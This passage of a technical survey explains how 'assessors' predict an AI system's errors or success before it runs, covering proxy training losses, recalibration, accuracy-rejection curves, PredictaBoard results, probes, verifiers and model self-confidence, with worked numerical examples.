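| Unsigned logistic | Absolute | +3 |
| Unsigned logistic | Unsigned squared | +8 |
| Signed logistic | Signed simple | +4 |
| Signed logistic | Signed squared | +7 |
| Signed simple | Absolute | −10 |
| Signed squared | Unsigned squared | −9 |

Training on the logistic error worked better than training on the squared error, even for a company that wants to predict the squared error. Its total of +8 over ten datasets requires at least eight wins and allows at most one loss. Training on the absolute error also predicted the squared error better than training on the squared error did, but its total of +3 is much weaker evidence, since it could mean three wins and seven ties, or six wins, three losses and one tie. The other three kinds of assessor gave similar patterns.

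The totals make the gains in rank correlation look larger than they were, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues acknowledge for the logistic losses. A win only requires a statistically significant difference, and with many records even a tiny difference can be significant. The records are also not fully independent. The software dataset has 145 projects, so after two 70/30 splits the assessor's test set covers only about 13 of them, each repeated for 255 similar models. If the resampling treated every record as a separate observation, the confidence interval for that dataset would be too narrow.

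In classification, training on the logarithmic score improved the ranking for the quadratic score on 8 of 10 datasets and for the spherical score on 9 of 10. The quadratic score was also a good proxy for the spherical score. The spherical score was a poor proxy for the other two, although as a proxy for the quadratic score it lowered the rank correlation by an average of only 0.006.

A classifier's probabilities also limit how much any assessor can add. If a classifier gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these already imply an expected loss for its answer. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan, 2025) proves that another model can improve on this estimate only if the classifier's probabilities are miscalibrated on some group of instances that can be identified from their features. If the probabilities are calibrated within every such group, no choice of training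 loss will give an assessor a better estimate than the classifier's own. An assessor could still be useful because its estimate is available before the classifier runs.

### Why signed losses do badly

Training on a signed loss worked much worse than training on an unsigned one, even though a signed loss contains more information. This is because positive and negative errors can cancel out. Suppose the energy model is equally likely to be 2 kWh too high or 2 kWh too low for a household. The average signed error is 0, so an assessor trained on signed errors will learn to predict 0. Squaring that prediction gives an expected squared error of 0, but the squared error is always 4. An assessor trained on absolute errors would predict 2, which gives the correct squared error of 4.

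Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observed this underestimation in the Parkinson's data for all five kinds of subject model. In most of their regression datasets the errors centred on zero, as one would expect from reasonably good models. An assessor can predict signed error well only if the subject system's predictions are consistently too high or too low for some kind of household. A developer who finds such a pattern would usually do better to correct the energy model itself.

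### Why the logistic error might do well

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest that training on squared errors penalises outliers twice. The energy model's loss already squares its errors, and an assessor is usually trained to minimise the square of its own errors. Suppose most households have errors of about 1 kWh and one has an error of 10, so their squared errors are about 1 and 100. If the assessor predicts 1 for all of them, it is off by 99 on the unusual household, which adds 9,801 to its training loss. Training will therefore distort the assessor's predictions for many ordinary households to bring its prediction for that one slightly closer. This is a waste if the large error came from something unforeseeable, such as a burst pipe that left a heater running. Logistic errors never exceed 1, so an outlier has far less influence on training.

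Statisticians studied the same problem long before assessors existed. *Variance Function Estimation* (Davidian and Carroll, 1986) compared three ways of learning how the spread of a model's errors depends on its inputs. Each fits a second regression, either to the squared errors, the absolute errors or the logarithms of the absolute errors. When the errors were exactly normal, squared errors were the most efficient. Absolute errors were 12% less efficient, so using them took about 14% more data to reach the same precision, and logarithms were 59% less efficient. But two bad observations in a thousand were enough to cancel the advantage of squared errors. The paper also found that outliers matter more when estimating the spread of errors than when estimating an average. Its theory assumes symmetric errors and a simple formula for their spread, so it doesn't cover XGBoost directly, but it makes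 the double-penalty account more plausible.

They also warned against compressing errors too much. The logarithm of an error close to zero is a large negative number, so a lucky, almost perfect estimate becomes an outlier. They recommended removing a few of the smallest errors before taking logarithms. The logistic error avoids this problem because it is nearly proportional to the absolute error when errors are small.

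The explanation is less satisfying for classification, where the best proxy stretches the bad results instead of compressing them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose that the phenomenon is reversed there. Most of their classifiers rarely gave the correct class a probability below 0.2, and the quadratic and spherical scores may give these rare failures too little weight. This fits the one dataset where the logarithmic score was a poor proxy for the quadratic score. In that dataset, from particle physics, the probabilities given to the correct class clustered around 0.5, so there was no small set of confident failures to emphasise. But to choose a loss this way, one would need to know in advance whether stretching or compressing the bad results works better. For a new problem, the practical course is to try several losses on validation data.

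### What rank correlation leaves out

Squaring absolute errors doesn't change their order, so the household with the largest absolute error also has the largest squared error. Converting the logistic assessor's predictions to absolute or squared error doesn't change their order either. Its rank correlation is therefore the same for both targets, and the +3 and +8 come from comparing one ranking with those of two other assessors. In these results, logistic error is the best training loss, followed by absolute error and then squared error. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues remark that their results appear to be transitive, meaning that if one loss beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. For unsigned losses, this is largely a consequence of using rank correlation, apart from ties and predictions outside the valid range.

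Like AUROC, rank correlation ignores the size of the predictions. That doesn't matter to a company that always contacts the 1,000 households with the lowest predicted errors, but it does to one that contacts every household whose predicted error is below a fixed limit.

Even for a quota, rank correlation may not measure what the company cares about, because it gives the same weight to a mistake in the middle of the list as to one at the end. If nine households have an error of 1 kWh and a tenth has an error of 10 kWh, the tenth accounts for 100 of the total squared error of 109. An assessor could rank the other nine slightly better than another assessor does, but miss the tenth and leave the company with a much larger total squared error.

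### Converting an average

In the earlier example of a household whose errors vary, the error will be either 1 or 3 kWh with equal probability, and the assessor has no information that indicates which. The squared error will be 1 or 9, so the true expected squared error is 5.

An assessor trained on absolute errors would at best predict the average of the 1 and 3 kWh errors, which is 2 kWh. Squaring this gives 4. If the mean absolute error over all households is also 2 kWh, the same two errors have logistic errors of 0.27 and 0.68. An assessor trained on logistic errors would at best predict their average, 0.47, which converts back to 1.87 kWh and gives about 3.5 when squared. Each assessor has learned its own loss perfectly, but both underestimate the mean squared error, which is 5. This happens because converting an average generally gives a different result from averaging the converted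 values.

*TranSUN* (2025) describes the general rule, which follows from Jensen's inequality. When the conversion formula curves upwards, as squaring does, converting an average gives too low a result. Yu, Liu and colleagues encountered the problem at Alibaba, in models that predict quantities such as how much a customer will spend. A few very large values dominate such data, so engineers often train on a compressed version and convert the predictions back.

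They found that on a public dataset called CIKM16, a model trained on logarithms put 67.5% of pairs in the right order, compared with 66.9% for a model trained on the original values. But the actual total was 35% higher than the total it predicted, while the other model's total was off by 11%. They also tried the arctangent, which flattens out for large values much as the logistic error does. On the training data, it had the worst bias of the three compressions they compared, with an actual total about 4.6 times the predicted one. That figure doesn't carry over to assessors trained with the logistic error, because the function is different and these models weren't assessors. But it does suggest that a model trained with a strongly compressed loss can rank well and still give predictions of entirely the wrong size.

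The size of the bias depends on how the errors are distributed. If a household's errors follow a normal distribution around zero, the square of the average absolute error is 2/π, or 64%, of the expected squared error. This percentage is the same however large the errors are, so multiplying every prediction by 1.57 would correct the bias. No constant corrects the logistic assessor, because it underestimates by a larger proportion when the energy model's errors are larger. Its converted prediction is about 48% of the true value for a household whose average error matches the overall mean, and about 22% for one whose errors are three times as large.

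Real electricity data may not follow a normal distribution. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports a mean absolute error of 0.0216 and a root mean squared error of 0.0401 for a model of one household's power consumption. The square of the mean absolute error is only 29% of the mean squared error, because short spikes in consumption cause a few very large errors. An assessor could do better than 29% to the extent that it can predict the spikes, but the bias would remain for spikes that are unpredictable.

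### What happens at a fixed threshold

Suppose the company serves equal numbers of three kinds of household. It contacts households with an expected squared error of at most 4.5, and each of its assessors perfectly predicts the loss it was trained on.

| Household | Possible errors, equally likely (kWh) | True expected squared error | Converted from absolute error | Converted from logistic error |
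|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | always 2.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Variable | 1 or 3 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Erratic | 0 or 4 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

Only the steady households should get recommendations. With either proxy, the company contacts all three kinds of household, and the average squared error among those contacted is 5.8 instead of 4.4. If the company notices the problem and lowers the limit to 4.2, it will drop the steady households and keep the other two kinds. The logistic assessor ranks the erratic households first, although they have by far the highest expected squared error.

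The example is extreme because the three kinds of household have almost the same average error and differ mainly in how much the error varies. In practice, households with larger average errors usually have larger squared errors too, so a proxy can rank households well overall. But a compressed loss still tends to favour households with occasional large errors over those with constant moderate ones, and squared error is used precisely to penalise large errors.

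Classification scores have the same problem, but the bias can go in either direction. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, its average quadratic score is 0.18. Converting its average logarithmic score to a quadratic score gives 0.02, which is too low. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 instead, the average quadratic score is 0.83 and the converted score is 0.86, which is slightly too high.

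### Recalibrating the predictions

The company can correct much of the error in the converted predictions and still keep the better ranking. It runs the assessor on a validation set of households whose actual consumption is known, sorts them by converted prediction and divides them into groups. It computes the actual average squared error for each group, fits a rising curve from the predictions to these averages, and passes every future prediction through the curve. If converted predictions around 3.5 correspond to an average squared error of 5, a new household with a prediction of 3.5 gets a corrected prediction of 5. As long as the curve always rises, the ranking and its rank correlation stay the same.

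A simpler correction, known as smearing, multiplies every prediction by the same factor. For a model trained on logarithms, the factor is the average ratio of actual values to predictions converted back to the original scale. Yu and colleagues tested smearing on CIKM16, where it reduced the discrepancy between the predicted and actual totals from 35% to under 2%. The corrected model's root mean squared error was also about 9% lower than that of a model trained on the original values. This is the best available evidence that training on a proxy and then correcting the predictions can beat training directly on the target loss, but it comes from recommendation data, not assessors. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did not report this comparison for their own proxies.

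A single factor for all inputs is often too crude. *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026), which uses predicted squared errors to handle missing survey answers, warns that a constant factor can leave a lasting error when the right factor depends on the inputs. The right factor varies in the table of households, where predictions converted from absolute error need a factor of 1 for steady households, 1.25 for variable ones and 2 for erratic ones.

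Recalibrating with a rising curve can't fully repair this case either, because it changes the size of the predictions but can't correct their ranking. The assessor trained on absolute error gives steady households a higher prediction than the other two kinds, although their expected squared error is the lowest. Without reversing that order, the best a curve can do is give all three kinds the overall average of 5.8. The company would then contact nobody, which avoids bad recommendations but misses the steady households.

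The validation set also has to be large, because a group's average squared error depends heavily on the few households with the largest errors. The outliers that made direct training difficult are therefore a problem here too. They do less harm because the company only has to estimate one curve, while a model trained on squared errors has to learn how those errors depend on every feature of a household.

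Another option is to train the assessor to minimise the absolute size of its own prediction errors instead of their squares. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the best forecast is the average under squared error and the median under absolute error. Squaring the energy model's median absolute error gives its median squared error, so a prediction of one can be converted to the other without bias. But the median doesn't reflect how large the occasional big errors are. If the energy model's errors follow a normal distribution around zero, the median squared error is only 0.455 times the average.

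The choice between average and median also affects how the company should check its assessor. Gneiting simulated a quantity that behaves exactly like the squared error of a model with normal errors, with an average of about 1. One forecaster knew the process and always predicted the true average for the day, while another predicted 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a clearly higher mean squared error (7.61 against 5.07). If the company used mean absolute error to choose an assessor of squared errors, it could choose one that predicts errors close to zero and approves every household. Mean squared error and R², the measures that Tešić and colleagues suggest for continuous scores, reward predicting the average.

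An assessor that predicts the whole distribution of a household's error would avoid the conversion problem. The company could use the probabilities of a 1 kWh error and a 3 kWh error to compute the expected squared error, the expected absolute error or the chance of an error above any limit it chose. Predicting a distribution is also closer to the original definition of an assessor. But such an assessor has to learn more from the same records, and the probabilities of rare large errors are again the hardest to estimate.

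## How good assessors are, and how this is measured

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which system is safer to use. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who built the PredictaBoard benchmark, illustrate this with two driving systems. One fails predictably at night, while the other fails less often but at random. Suppose each makes ten journeys. The first car completes all seven day journeys safely and fails on all three night journeys, so its accuracy is 70%. The second completes eight safely, but its owner has no way to predict the two failures. An owner who stays at home after dark can use the first car for all seven day journeys without a failure, but no rule for choosing journeys will make the second car more than 80% reliable.

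PredictaBoard evaluates each system together with its assessor, by how many instances the pair can accept at a given level of accuracy. Scoring the assessor alone would be misleading, because an assessor can score perfectly on a system that always fails.

### The accuracy-rejection curve

An accuracy-rejection curve shows how accurate a system is on the instances that remain after its assessor has rejected the least promising ones. To draw it, a tester sorts the instances by predicted probability of success, rejects them one at a time from the bottom, and plots the accuracy on the rest against the share rejected. Suppose a language model answers ten questions, and its assessor gave these predictions before it ran:

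| Predicted probability | Outcome | Share accepted, down to this row | Accuracy on accepted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 10% | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | right | 20% | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | right | 30% | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | right | 40% | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | wrong | 50% | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | right | 60% | 0.83 |
| 0.60 | right | 70% | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | wrong | 80% | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | right | 90% | 0.78 |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 0.70 |

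Accepting every question gives an accuracy of 70%. Rejecting the question rated 0.30 raises it to 78%, but also rejecting the one rated 0.40 lowers it to 75%, because the model would have got that question right.

The predictably valid region, or PVR, is the largest share of instances the pair can accept while accuracy stays at or above a chosen minimum. In this example the PVR is 70% for a minimum accuracy of 80%, and 40% for a minimum of 90%. With a minimum of 90%, car N has a PVR of 70% and car R has a PVR of zero. With a minimum of 80%, car R can make every journey, while car N can make only eight (the seven by day and one by night). Which car is better therefore depends on how many failures its owner will tolerate.

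A PVR from a small test can also be misleading. The 40% in the example is based on four correct answers in a row, and a model that is right only 47% of the time would get four in a row right about once in twenty attempts. To be 95% confident that accuracy on accepted instances is above 95%, a tester needs at least 59 accepted instances, all answered correctly.

The area under the curve summarises all possible cut-offs in one number. With ten instances, it is roughly the average of the last column, 0.87. Rejecting questions at random would give 0.70, and a perfect ranking would give 0.94. But the area rises with the system's accuracy as well as the assessor's skill. A model that is right 90% of the time has an area of 0.90 even if its assessor rejects questions at random.

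*Why Don't You Know?*, a 2026 study of uncertainty in language models, removes most of this effect with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is the improvement over random rejection divided by the largest possible improvement. In the example, it is (0.872 − 0.700) / (0.935 − 0.700), or 0.73. The ratio is useful for comparing assessors, but the PVR is closer to what a user needs to know about the pair.

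### Why Brier scores need a correction

Brier scores can rank several assessors of one system on the same test, but they can't fairly compare assessors of systems with different accuracies. The assessor in the ten-question example has a Brier score of 0.159. For a model that is right 90% of the time, an assessor that always predicts 0.9 gets a better score, 0.09.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also use a score that the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. It measures each prediction against the system's average success rate. In its squared-error form, the score for one prediction is:

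W = [(c − y)² − (p − y)²] / D

Here p is the predicted probability, y is the outcome (1 or 0) and c is the system's success rate. D is (1 − c)² if p is at least c, and c² if p is lower. The fraction divides the improvement over predicting c by D, the largest improvement that a prediction on that side of c could have made. An assessor that always predicts c therefore scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, whatever the system's accuracy.

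In the example, c is 0.7. The correct answer with a prediction of 0.95 scores (0.09 − 0.0025) / 0.09, or 0.97. The wrong answer with a prediction of 0.75 scores (0.49 − 0.5625) / 0.09, or −0.81. The average over all ten questions is 0.30.

The correction becomes unstable for very accurate systems. If a system succeeds 95% of the time and the assessor predicts 0.99 for an instance that then fails, the score for that instance is −31. One such failure can outweigh dozens of good predictions, so a tester needs many instances to get a reliable average.

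### What PredictaBoard found

Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 assessors, making 492 pairs. Each assessor combined one of four text embeddings with one of three classifiers. The researchers trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test with up to ten answer options per question. They then tested the assessors on other MMLU-Pro questions and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which earlier language models had done worse than the average person.

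Even on MMLU-Pro, most pairs performed close to guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. According to the PredictaBoard project page, the best pairs perform well when the required accuracy is 80%. Their valid regions shrank sharply at 90% and almost disappeared above 95%. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the threshold, so the best pair at 80% was not always the best at 90%. The top pairs consistently included models with high average accuracy.

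A simple calculation shows why an AUROC of 0.7 runs out so quickly. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and the assessor's ratings of its successes and failures form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The AUROC determines how far apart the curves are, and so how many instances the pair can accept:

| Required accuracy | PVR with AUROC 0.70 | PVR with AUROC 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 42% | 77% |
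| 95% | 8% | 51% |
| 99% | under 0.01% | 10% |

Real ratings don't follow bell curves exactly, but the pattern is similar to PredictaBoard's. Raising the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.84 less than doubles the PVR at 90% required accuracy, but multiplies it by about six at 95%. Small improvements in an assessor therefore matter most to users who can tolerate very few errors.

Newer models now outperform all 41 that Pacchiardi and colleagues tested, so the specific valid regions they reported are out of date. The accuracy thresholds are also becoming less useful. A model that answers 92% of MMLU-Pro correctly has a PVR of 100% at a required accuracy of 90%, even without an assessor. For such models, the useful thresholds are 99% and above.

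### On unfamiliar questions

The best pairs on BIG-Bench Hard were different from the best pairs on MMLU-Pro and had smaller valid regions at the thresholds tested. An assessor chosen for its results on familiar questions may therefore be the wrong choice for new ones.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, measured a similar drop with the same general method. They trained assessors on embeddings of trivia questions from a dataset called TriviaQA, one for each of six language models, then tested them on other subjects. They compared these with a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the subject model's internal activations after it has processed the question but before it answers. The probe takes the average activations for questions the model got right and for those it got wrong, and rates each new question by its position along the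 line between them. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the six models:

| Test questions | Embedding assessor | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The embedding assessor was slightly better than the probe on familiar questions and worse almost everywhere else. On simple arithmetic, its average was below 0.5, and for one model it was 0.34. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect that it relied on spurious features, as Zhou and colleagues suspected of their own embedding-based assessor. The probe needed 2,560 training questions to match its results from the full set of about 48,500. But it needs access to the model's internals, which outside auditors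 often lack, and it did no better than the embedding assessor on GSM8K. Its failure on GSM8K may be specific to training on trivia, because *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that probes trained on maths and coding questions could predict success on those subjects.

A probe-like detector in *DRIFT* (2026) also produced one of the more encouraging accuracy-rejection curves. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B answered 85.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose to 91.6% when the detector rejected a fifth of them, 95.6% at two-fifths and 97.7% at three-fifths. The PVR at 95% required accuracy was therefore at least 60%, far above what PredictaBoard's assessors achieved. However, the comparison favours the detector, because it was tested on familiar trivia and with a model that was already accurate on it.

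*DRIFT* also gives the area under this curve as 0.875, although a curve through those four points should have an area of about 0.95. The discrepancy could come from a different way of computing the area, so areas from different studies may not be directly comparable.

### Why results vary so much between studies

Published AUROCs for assessors and similar predictors range from about 0.5 to above 0.9. Much of this variation comes from the test data. Prediction is easy when the data mixes very easy and very hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two programming tasks that a coding agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once.

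Suppose a predictor scores attempts only by which task is easier. The 20 attempts contain ten successes and ten failures, which make 100 pairs of a success and a failure. In 81 pairs, the success comes from the easy task and the failure from the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task, so they tie and each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, even though the predictor uses no information about any particular attempt beyond its task.

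If the agent instead solves one task 60% of the time and the other 40%, the same calculation gives an AUROC of only 0.60, even though the predictor knows the exact probability of success on each task. No assessor could do better, because the remaining variation in outcomes is chance. An AUROC of 0.60 on tasks of similar difficulty can therefore reflect a better assessor than 0.85 on tasks of mixed difficulty.

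*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) expresses the general relationship as a formula:

AUROC (pooled) = λ × AUROC (within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC (between)

"Within" covers pairs of attempts by the same model at the same problem, and "between" covers all other pairs. λ (lambda) is the share of pairs that are within. An assessor always scores 0.5 on the within part because it gives both attempts the same prediction. In most tests each model attempts each problem once, so λ is zero and the AUROC depends entirely on differences between problems and models.

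Relying on task difficulty is a serious problem for predictors that monitor a run in progress, because they are supposed to detect when a particular run is going wrong. It is less serious for an assessor, whose job is to estimate difficulty in advance. But an assessor's score still depends on how much difficulty varies in the test and how much of the outcome is luck. No assessor can predict differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, these differences accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes for two Llama models that attempted 522 coding issues repeatedly.

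Testing many systems together also raises the AUROC, because a predictor can rank a strong system's successes above a weak system's failures without using any information about the tasks. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, showed this with results from 497 agents on 17 benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715, because the agents differed in ability. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806, even though this method can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* tested seven recent and more similar models, and found that predicting from the model's identity alone gave 0.57.

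An AUROC is more informative next to a baseline that ignores the task and a ceiling that uses the task's measured difficulty. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) provides both for coding agents. The baseline is the agent's average success rate or, for the unseen benchmarks, the average of its underlying language model. The ceiling comes from a statistical model fitted to all the results, including those it has to predict.

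| Benchmark | Average only | Best predictor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| SWE-bench Pro, unseen in training | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| GSO, unseen in training | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The predictor scores 0.794 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the average alone gives 0.732. That is less than a third of the way from this baseline to the ceiling, compared with a little over half on SWE-bench Verified. Many of these predictors also read the reference solution and the tests that check it, which don't exist for a user's new bug. A version that read only the problem description reached 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified, which is a better guide to what an assessor could achieve in use.

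Assessors score lower when tasks are compared only within one benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer's best predictor had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured difficulty of new tasks from familiar benchmarks, and 0.23 on benchmarks it had not seen. In *Messier* (2026), a study of 9,299 agent tasks, the correlation with difficulty across all benchmarks was 0.51, compared with 0.47 for a simple baseline. Within benchmarks, the predictor's correlation was 0.26. These predictors can help sort a list of tasks, but their estimate for any single task is rough.

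The same effects help explain why the demand-based assessors in the general scales study averaged 0.84 while PredictaBoard's best pairs reached about 0.7. Both studies score one language model at a time, so differences in strength between systems matter little. But the general scales questions came from 20 benchmarks and ranged from trivial to extremely hard, while PredictaBoard's familiar questions all came from one demanding test. The assessors also used different features, so we can't tell from the published numbers how much of the gap comes from better assessors. To find out, researchers would need to run both kinds of assessor on the same models and questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* is meant to provide this kind of shared test.

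## Predicting in advance compared with self-confidence and checking the answer

A verifier receives the output as well as the instance, so an ideal verifier is at least as accurate as an ideal assessor if both have the same evaluation records and background knowledge. If the output contains nothing useful, the verifier can ignore it and make the same prediction as the assessor.

Suppose a language model multiplies 100 pairs of large numbers and gets 60 right, and nothing about the numbers indicates which ones it will get wrong. The best an assessor can do is predict 0.6 every time, for a Brier score of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.5. A verifier that checks only the last digit of each answer does better. All 60 right answers pass this check. Suppose 20 of the 40 wrong ones do too. The verifier gives each of the 80 answers that pass a probability of 0.75, because 60 of them are right, and gives the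 20 that fail a probability of 0. Its Brier score is 0.15 and its AUROC is 0.75.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, measured how much the output adds in practice. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer MMLU questions correctly. One version trained only on Llama's past results and the other on the results of eight models. These are the AUROCs:

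| What the predictor sees | Trained on Llama's results | Trained on eight models' results |
|---|---|---|
| Question only (an assessor) | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

A predictor that sees which option Llama chose can compare that choice with what it knows about the subject. Seeing the full response improves its predictions further, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the way the model phrases its answers.

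### When seeing the answer doesn't help

Real verifiers can perform much worse than an ideal one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to estimate whether a coding agent built on the same model would succeed at each of 100 programming tasks. Before the run, the estimating model could read the task and the existing code. Afterwards, it could also read the finished patch.

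| Model | AUROC before the run | AUROC after seeing the patch | AUROC when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

With only 100 tasks, the differences are not statistically significant, so the study can't establish that reading the patch makes estimates worse. But it found no sign that reading the patch improves them, as it would for an ideal verifier. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task about a web browser's dark mode, the estimated chance of success before the run was 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after reading a sensible-looking patch, but the patch failed.

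The estimates were also far too high at both stages. Gemini's predictions before the run averaged 99%, but its agent succeeded on 22% of the tasks. Unlike an assessor, none of these estimators had been trained on records of past successes and failures.

### What an assessor offers in return

The most obvious advantage of an assessor is that it can save the time and money spent on a run. Each coding run in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could take about 15 minutes, and a standard review of the patch cost another $0.23. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) reports that a trained predictor that reads only the question took under a millisecond, while generating an answer and measuring the model's confidence in it took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds.

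An assessor can also prevent harm that a verifier would detect only afterwards, unless the verifier checked every action, such as a payment, before the agent carried it out.

An assessor makes its prediction before the system writes a code patch, so a persuasive patch can't mislead it. An outside auditor can build an assessor from test results alone, while other methods need data that the provider may withhold, such as the model's token probabilities or internal activations. An assessor can also predict a measure that the system itself never estimates, such as the likely error of a household energy forecast.

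A developer can still use both, with an assessor before the run and a verifier after it.

### Asking the system itself

A system's own confidence before it answers can offer some of the same advantages without needing evaluation records. Kaddour and colleagues trace the idea to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", and showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

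Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether such judgements say anything specific about the model making them. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. For a typical model on each benchmark, they repeated the question 20 times and used the share of "yes" answers as its confidence. They compared this with the average judgement of all the models and with a deliberately crude classifier that measures features such as text length and counts words such as "maybe" and "stuck". One version of the classifier read only the benchmark question, while another also read what the model wrote when it considered its confidence. These are the AUROCs:

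| Benchmark and model | Own judgement | All models' judgement | Classifier, question only | Classifier, question and confidence reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
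| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

The largest gap is on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, where the classifier reached 0.79 and the model's own judgement 0.47. But that classifier read the model's reasoning about its confidence, so it isn't a pure assessor. The classifier that read only the question reached 0.66 on LegalBench, the only row where it was clearly better than the model's own judgement. It was about equal on MATH and MMLU-Pro, and worse in the other four rows. It only measures surface features of the text, so a more sophisticated assessor would probably score higher.

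In every row, the average judgement of all the models was at least as good as the model's own. Moran and Whiting also looked at questions that one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't. After accounting for differences in the models' overall accuracy, the more confident model was hardly more likely to do better. The models seem to be judging how hard a question is for language models in general.

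Mathematics no longer appears to be an exception, because Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models often solved the problem when asked whether they could. Solving it can produce a good estimate, but it uses much of the computation that asking in advance would save.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues got much better results from self-confidence in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol Pays Off* (2026). They asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, for its chance of solving competition maths problems. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.859 before it answered and 0.885 afterwards. The two figures come from different sets of problems, and the first excludes 94 of 423 problems because they had no usable estimate. The problems also cover ten levels of difficulty, which makes a high AUROC easier to reach. A system's own advance estimate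 can still be useful, and no assessor in the studies covered here has beaten this one on the same problems.

A small agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) is at the other extreme. Before training, and with random sampling turned off, it gave a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the start of each of 64 household tasks in a text-based simulation.

### Adding past results

Much of the difference between assessors and self-confidence comes from the evaluation records, which a developer can also give to the subject system. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether a judge would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". Small models typically did no better than guessing, but on most datasets their predictions improved greatly when the prompt included a "report card" with the model's most common grade on each dataset. The test questions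 came from the same datasets, so part of the gain may come from recognising which dataset a question belongs to.

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models on their own past results. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics left out of training. But on topics far from the training data, confidence mostly followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favours one answer. For one model tested on medical questions, confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

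Consistency is a reasonable guide to correctness when a model is usually right. It fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, and on many such questions the trained confidence was much too high. An assessor could learn to predict these confident errors if its records include similar ones, but it would be just as likely as the trained confidence to miss kinds of error that the records don't cover.

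Nguyen asked when it is worth training a separate predictor at all. The study used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and a simple predictor trained on embeddings of about 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions for each model. It compared this predictor with two signals that need no training. These are the average AUROCs:

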